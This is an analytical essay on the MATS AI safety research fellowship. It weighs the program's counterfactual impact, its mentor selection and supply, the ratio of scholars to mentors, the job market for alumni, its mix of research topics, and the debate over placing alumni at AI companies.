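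One winter mentor reasoned that without their stream, two fewer people would have done such a fellowship, but not necessarily the two who worked in it, because at least one of them had an offer from another mentor. A strong candidate who loses one place often finds another, and someone further down the list misses out instead. The effect of adding a place is therefore whatever the program does for the last person admitted, and judging it by the average alumnus's career may greatly overstate it.

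Alumni also estimated the program's effect themselves. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (This is separate from the 78% working on alignment.) The figure is hard to use because "possibly" is a weak claim and MATS does not report the two answers separately. The estimates of speed are more specific. Of the alumni, 10% said that MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% said that it made the work much better.

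When asked about jobs, 49% of respondents said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognize. Only 8% said it had not helped their progress in hiring. However, a former machine-learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, and a PhD student's relationship with their supervisor suffered slightly. One person found the experience slightly negative overall and became less involved in AI safety afterwards.

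In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kidd explains that MATS emphasizes acceleration over conversion, because researchers take a long time to train and usually need an apprenticeship with one of a few available mentors. He therefore argues that bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed out is the wrong test of the program. In his view, without MATS, junior researchers would realistically apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. This is a reasonable account of what the program might do for someone already committed to the field. It also makes the 75% figure less relevant, since the share of alumni in AI safety doesn't measure how much sooner they arrived. The closest published evidence is the estimates of publication speed, in which about a quarter of alumni reported a gain of at least a month.

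Selection makes all of these results harder to interpret. MATS accepts people who have already shown ability and interest in AI safety, and Kidd describes many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in the field. A group chosen this way would do well without any program, but how well is unknown because the MATS reports include no comparison group.

The question seems to be open for other programs too. Clay publicly asked for someone to estimate what proportion of people would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports that nobody appears to have done so. It also notes that a program's job-offer or placement figures can differ between pages, which makes fair comparisons harder.

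Tracking rejected applicants would be the easiest improvement. MATS already has their names and application scores, and could look up their careers in the same public sources it uses for alumni. Comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed would be most useful, since they should be similar in ability. Rejected applicants can reapply, and some join other programs, so the comparison would only measure the effect of MATS over the next best option.

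Admitting some applicants by lottery would show more clearly how much the programs caused. Kidd set out the case for a lottery but also asked what the main benefits would be, and argued that the risk would fall on "broader civilization" more than on participants. The concern is presumably that a lottery would sometimes turn away a person who would have done important research. That loss is small if ranking the best applicants is largely guesswork, which was the conclusion of the analysis of MATS's selection data.

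The harder problem is getting enough people. If 75% of the admitted group and 60% of the rejected group later worked in AI safety, a lottery with 100 people on each side would measure that 15-point difference to within about 13 points either way. With 30 on each side, the margin would be about 23 points, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts. Even then, the result would describe applicants near the cutoff. MATS expects most of its effect to come from a few exceptional people, whom it would be reluctant to enter in a lottery. Kidd also cautions that short-term measures such as jobs and papers can mislead, because the final goal is to reduce catastrophic risk, and nobody can observe that reduction directly.

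## Mentor supply and the limits to growth

A mentorship program can grow by recruiting more mentors or by giving each one more people to supervise. MATS has mostly recruited more mentors, so the effect of its growth depends largely on who the new mentors are.

### How MATS chooses mentors

In 2023, researchers who wanted to mentor submitted a form, and MATS's executives chose among them. Rocket and colleagues report that the executives considered the expected reduction in catastrophic risk, the opinions of trusted experts, the applicant's research and mentoring experience, and whether the agenda might open up a new approach if existing ones failed. Two other considerations could count against a strong researcher. Someone who could already recruit through a university might gain little from MATS, and too many mentors with one style of research might push the whole field toward it.

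The executives then divided up the places. They might give an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a less experienced one any, but they might also prefer a new mentor's first scholar to an experienced mentor's eighth.

For Winter 2024-25, MATS brought in outside advisors and called the arrangement a "chain of trust". MATS chooses the advisors and selects mentors largely on the advisors' ratings. The mentors then choose scholars, who often choose their projects. MATS staff oversee each step but do not need to be experts in every branch of AI safety. According to MATS, staff listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from research nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers.

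Advisors rated mentor applicants, mostly in their own fields, on a scale from 1 to 10 and recommended how many scholars each should have. The median applicant received four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or higher. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly to offset possible biases among the advisors. For returning mentors, ratings from earlier scholars and research managers also affected how many scholars they were allotted.

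Altogether, 87 researchers applied and asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS planned to admit 80. It accepted 38 mentors (44%) and eventually 77 scholars. The breakdown by track accounts for 86 of the applicants:

| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
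| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave. AI agency covers theories of how ideal agents act and interact, and how to align them with one another.

One reader objected that statistics about the advisors' fields were too vague for outsiders to audit the process, and asked for the advisors' names. MATS replied that it had promised anonymity so that advisors would rate candidates honestly, as in anonymous peer review. The reader answered that anonymous review is a recent practice in science and doesn't have a great record. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisors, and the other two asked not to be named.

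Some of the listed advisors had a stake in the ratings. Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, for example, had all mentored for MATS. MATS ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves, but advisors could still favor people who shared their approach.

### Willing mentors, hours and money

MATS has often named "mentor time" as its main constraint. This can mean that few good researchers are willing to mentor, or that willing mentors have few hours to spare. Lack of money is a separate constraint, and the most important constraint has changed between cohorts.

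Despite a broad call for mentors, few people offered in Summer 2023. MATS had 15 mentors and said it had turned away only about two others who expressed interest. Funding also limited the number of scholars that summer. By the following winter, many mentors had fewer scholars than they wanted because funding was short. More money would have let existing mentors take more scholars, up to the maximum each had set. Nearly all mentors also expected another scholar to slow their own research, so mentors' time would probably have been the next limit.

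In governance, by contrast, MATS struggled to find interested mentors. In comments on the report by Rocket and colleagues, Kidd said MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for Summer 2023, and only one was interested. A second attempt that winter had little success. MATS then approached 25 researchers for the next two cohorts, and seven expressed interest. Kidd said money was not limiting the plans for Summer 2024, which included four governance mentors. He thought other fellowships were already using much of the available talent, and that some policy researchers might not want to be associated with alignment or with Berkeley's rationalist community.

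By Winter 2024-25, 15 people had applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six. A lack of volunteers alone could no longer explain the track's small size.

In the same cohort, a surplus of mentor applicants did not guarantee enough mentors. These applicants had asked for almost three times as many scholars as MATS planned to admit, yet MATS finished three short of its target. Some accepted mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them. MATS gave more places to other mentors and added some mentors from its waiting list, but this was less successful than it had hoped. MATS did not explain why mentors declined places, though they may have lacked time or found too few suitable applicants. For Summer 2025, the number of prospective mentors rose to 115.

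Money seems less scarce now. For Summer 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of compute, up from $15,000 and $12,000 in Summer 2026. At 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, the new stipend is $40 an hour, the same rate as in Summer 2023. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by someone who mapped the field's organizations for MATS that spring, mentions an "incoming flood of 2026 funding". But each place also costs more, so the stipends and compute budgets for 120 fellows in Summer 2026 would cover only 75 on the 2027 terms.

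### Scholars per mentor

MATS's published totals show how it grew. The Summer 2025 figures come from MATS's presentation of that cohort's projects, and MATS announced the Summer 2026 figures before that program began.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
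| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2026, the number of scholars doubled while the number of mentors rose almost sevenfold:

change in scholars = change in mentors × change in scholars per mentor

2.0 = 6.7 × 0.3

If these totals are comparable, all of the growth came from adding mentors. With four scholars each, 100 mentors would have supervised 400 people.

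However, the ratio does not show how many scholars a typical mentor supervises. If three researchers jointly mentor six scholars, the ratio is two, although each mentor may work with all six. Large joint streams such as the 2026 "megastream" therefore lower the ratio without necessarily giving scholars more attention. MATS also connects some fellows with whole research groups, including Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and this practice may add many names to the mentor list.

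The number of scholars per mentor also varies widely. Nanda had ten scholars in Winter 2023-24, and excluding his stream lowers the average from 2.7 to 2.4 for the other 22 mentors. Counting co-mentors as one, MATS estimated that the median scholar shared a mentor with two other scholars in Winter 2024-25, up from one in Summer 2024. Typical streams grew between those cohorts, even though the ratio of scholars to mentors fell over the longer period. The stream figures were provisional, and MATS has not given the same measure for 2026, so the drop in the ratio to 1.2 is weak evidence that fellows now get more individual supervision.

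### Whether more mentors means weaker ones

A program that needs seven times as many mentors may have to accept less capable ones. MATS has some protection against this because more people now apply. If all 57 mentors in Summer 2025 came from the 115 applicants, the acceptance rate was about 50%, up from 44% the previous winter. This is a small change, but acceptance rates do not measure whether the applicants were equally good in both rounds.

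Scholars' ratings of their mentors, a more direct measure of mentoring quality, did not fall during one period of growth. MATS reported an average rating of 8.0 out of 10 for Summer 2023 and 8.1 for the following winter, even though most of the winter mentors were new to the program. But most of the expansion came later, and scholars who have had no other research supervision may not recognize weak mentoring.

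SPAR has a lower bar for mentors than MATS, but at least some of its less established mentors soon met MATS's standard. BASIS lists four supervisors with MATS affiliations in SPAR's spring 2023 round. One of them, Asa Cooper Stickland, became a MATS mentor the following winter, as did Erik Jenner, another SPAR supervisor. A third SPAR supervisor, Marius Hobbhahn, later advised MATS on choosing mentors.

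The round also produced public research, including a paper on misinformation accepted by a student workshop at a major language-processing conference. BASIS acknowledged its list of publications was incomplete and did not compare the results of junior and senior mentors.

SPAR's recent growth does not seem to come from further lowering its admission standard for mentors. For spring 2026, SPAR offered about 50% more projects than in the previous round and said that it had not changed this standard. The average quality of mentors could still have changed, and SPAR did not report how mentees rated the larger group.

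### Whether larger cohorts add much

Growth might also achieve little if a few scholars produce most of the program's value. A reader of the Summer 2023 report suspected that the top one to five scholars produced most of the impact. MATS found this plausible and planned to investigate. It had also concluded that some of that summer's scholars were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them.

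Whether this is an argument against growth depends on how well MATS can identify the best people in advance. Suppose ten of 400 qualified applicants will prove exceptional. If selectors could rank everyone perfectly, ten places would be enough. If they could not tell applicants apart at all, 60 places would include an average of 1.5 exceptional people, and 120 would include three. The analysis of MATS's selection data suggests that ranking strong applicants is closer to the second case. Rocket and colleagues also describe the applicants who narrowly missed a place as generally quite talented. So even if a few people matter most, a larger cohort may be the most practical way to find them, provided the extra places do not reduce the quality of mentoring.

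MATS often presents alumni who founded organizations as examples of exceptional results, and it names Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex among the organizations they co-founded. Apollo already existed by the summer of 2023, when MATS was much smaller, so that success did not require a large cohort. It is too early to judge whether the 2026 cohorts will produce more such organizations.

### Jobs and funding afterwards

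The field may also not have enough jobs for the people it trains. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, complains that fellowships, courses and projects attract far more applicants than they can accept. More places would help those applicants, but might only shift the competition to jobs.

In MATS's own surveys, 75% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of Summer 2023, and over 60% did at the end of the following winter's program. During the winter program, the number of scholars who considered funding an obstacle rose. Rocket and colleagues suggest this may be because fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight afterwards. They also note that scholars had just received a stipend when they answered the first survey, which probably made funding seem less of a problem.

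Starting a new organization was also difficult. Kidd said in 2024 that many alumni who had tried to found projects struggled to raise money. A commenter suggested that $300,000 was a reasonable amount to raise and could support a team of about three for nine months. Kidd replied that the amount was a little low and asked why it would be easy to get.

MATS has grown faster since then. Its count of participants to date rose by 185 between the calls for Summer 2026 and Winter 2027, more than a third of the 500 technical researchers it estimated for the whole field in 2024. The field has probably grown since 2024, so this does not prove that there are too few jobs.

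A more specific problem is the shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors, which a three-month fellowship cannot quickly fix. In the short term, more graduates may therefore compete for the same supervisors. MATS's main answer is that some alumni will become mentors or start organizations that employ others, and its new founding track is meant to help with this. The new funding may also help, but the track and the funding both need time to create jobs.

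### Which research mentors pass on

Mentors recruit people to their own research agendas, so the choice of mentors also influences what the next group of researchers will study. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes the projects that fellowships offer as "more like a bet than a menu", and the risk is that fellowships all bet on the same few ideas.

About a third of projects in Summer 2023 involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI behavior, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. One reader worried that MATS was favoring work with quick, visible results over more speculative research, and thought the right shares might be half as large or smaller. MATS replied that projects that "touch reality" often have the highest expected value, and that it also supported speculative agendas in case a new approach was needed. It acknowledged that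 funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors and said it was looking for more varied funding.

Interpretability became more dominant the following winter, at 44% of scholars' research. Rocket and colleagues promised to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in favor of evaluations, oversight and control. MATS planned for interpretability to make up 35% in Summer 2024, and by Winter 2024-25 only 23% of scholars had mentors on the interpretability track. This is a large drop, although the categories may not match exactly.

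MATS achieved it partly by rejecting most interpretability applicants, accepting 29% of them compared with 61% in oversight and control. This selection means the program does not simply reproduce the available mentors' research preferences, but it also gives MATS and its advisors considerable influence over the field. Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and act.

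SPAR offers a different mix of topics from MATS. Of its 130 or more projects in spring 2026, about 45 concerned policy and governance and 18 concerned mechanistic interpretability, with some overlap between categories. People whose interests do not fit the MATS portfolio can therefore apply to SPAR, although its projects are part-time and unpaid.

### Hiring by AI companies

One published dispute is about whether MATS mainly trains staff for AI companies. Twenty-three scholars said before a career fair in Winter 2023-24 which organizations they wanted to see there, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. In the comments on the report by Rocket and colleagues, Akash, who works on AI policy, suspected that most scholars could do more good at government AI safety institutes, the evaluation group METR, or new organizations.

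Kidd replied that many scholars worked on interpretability or oversight, where companies had some of the leading teams. He added that people in the field increasingly expected the most useful alignment research to happen at companies. He also pointed out that the survey was about whom to invite to the fair and did not compare taking a job with founding an organization.

Akash answered that these interests were not fixed, because MATS chose both the mentors and the scholars. ERA, another fellowship, devoted two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Akash also argued that AI companies could attract and pay technical staff far more easily than governments, so the companies needed a charity's help less.

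Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias, defended the companies' alignment teams. He argued that it is extremely important for whoever builds artificial general intelligence to have an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He also thought newcomers would learn more in these teams, especially about engineering, and was sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations. His argument applied to safety teams, and he agreed that it would be bad if scholars wanted to join teams making AI more capable.

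Kidd did not dismiss the risk that young researchers might lose their commitment to safety inside a company, or find it hard to raise the alarm. But he cited mentors' ratings of how strongly reducing AI risk motivated their scholars. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars were rated 6 or higher. Another commenter was not reassured, because many of these mentors had themselves chosen to work at or closely with AI companies.

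Kidd then found that 63% of the scholars who scored 5 or lower had a mentor at an AI company, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or higher. He thought company mentors probably both judged more strictly and were more likely to have less committed scholars. The commenter considered the second explanation much more likely. The ratings are not enough to separate the two explanations, because company mentors and other mentors rated different scholars. The sample is also small, since if mentors rated about 55 scholars, only about eight scored 5 or lower, and about five of those had a company mentor.

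The disagreement about research mix is easier to test. Kidd said that MATS was not passing up opportunities to help AI governance and that it was limited by the number of available mentors. This was plausible in early 2024, when most of the researchers MATS approached were not interested. It is less convincing for the following winter, when MATS accepted six of the 15 people who applied to mentor governance and strategy work and gave them a total of eight scholars. Some of the rejected applicants may have fallen below its standard, and some of the accepted mentors may have wanted only one scholar, but by then the small share of governance work was partly MATS's choice.
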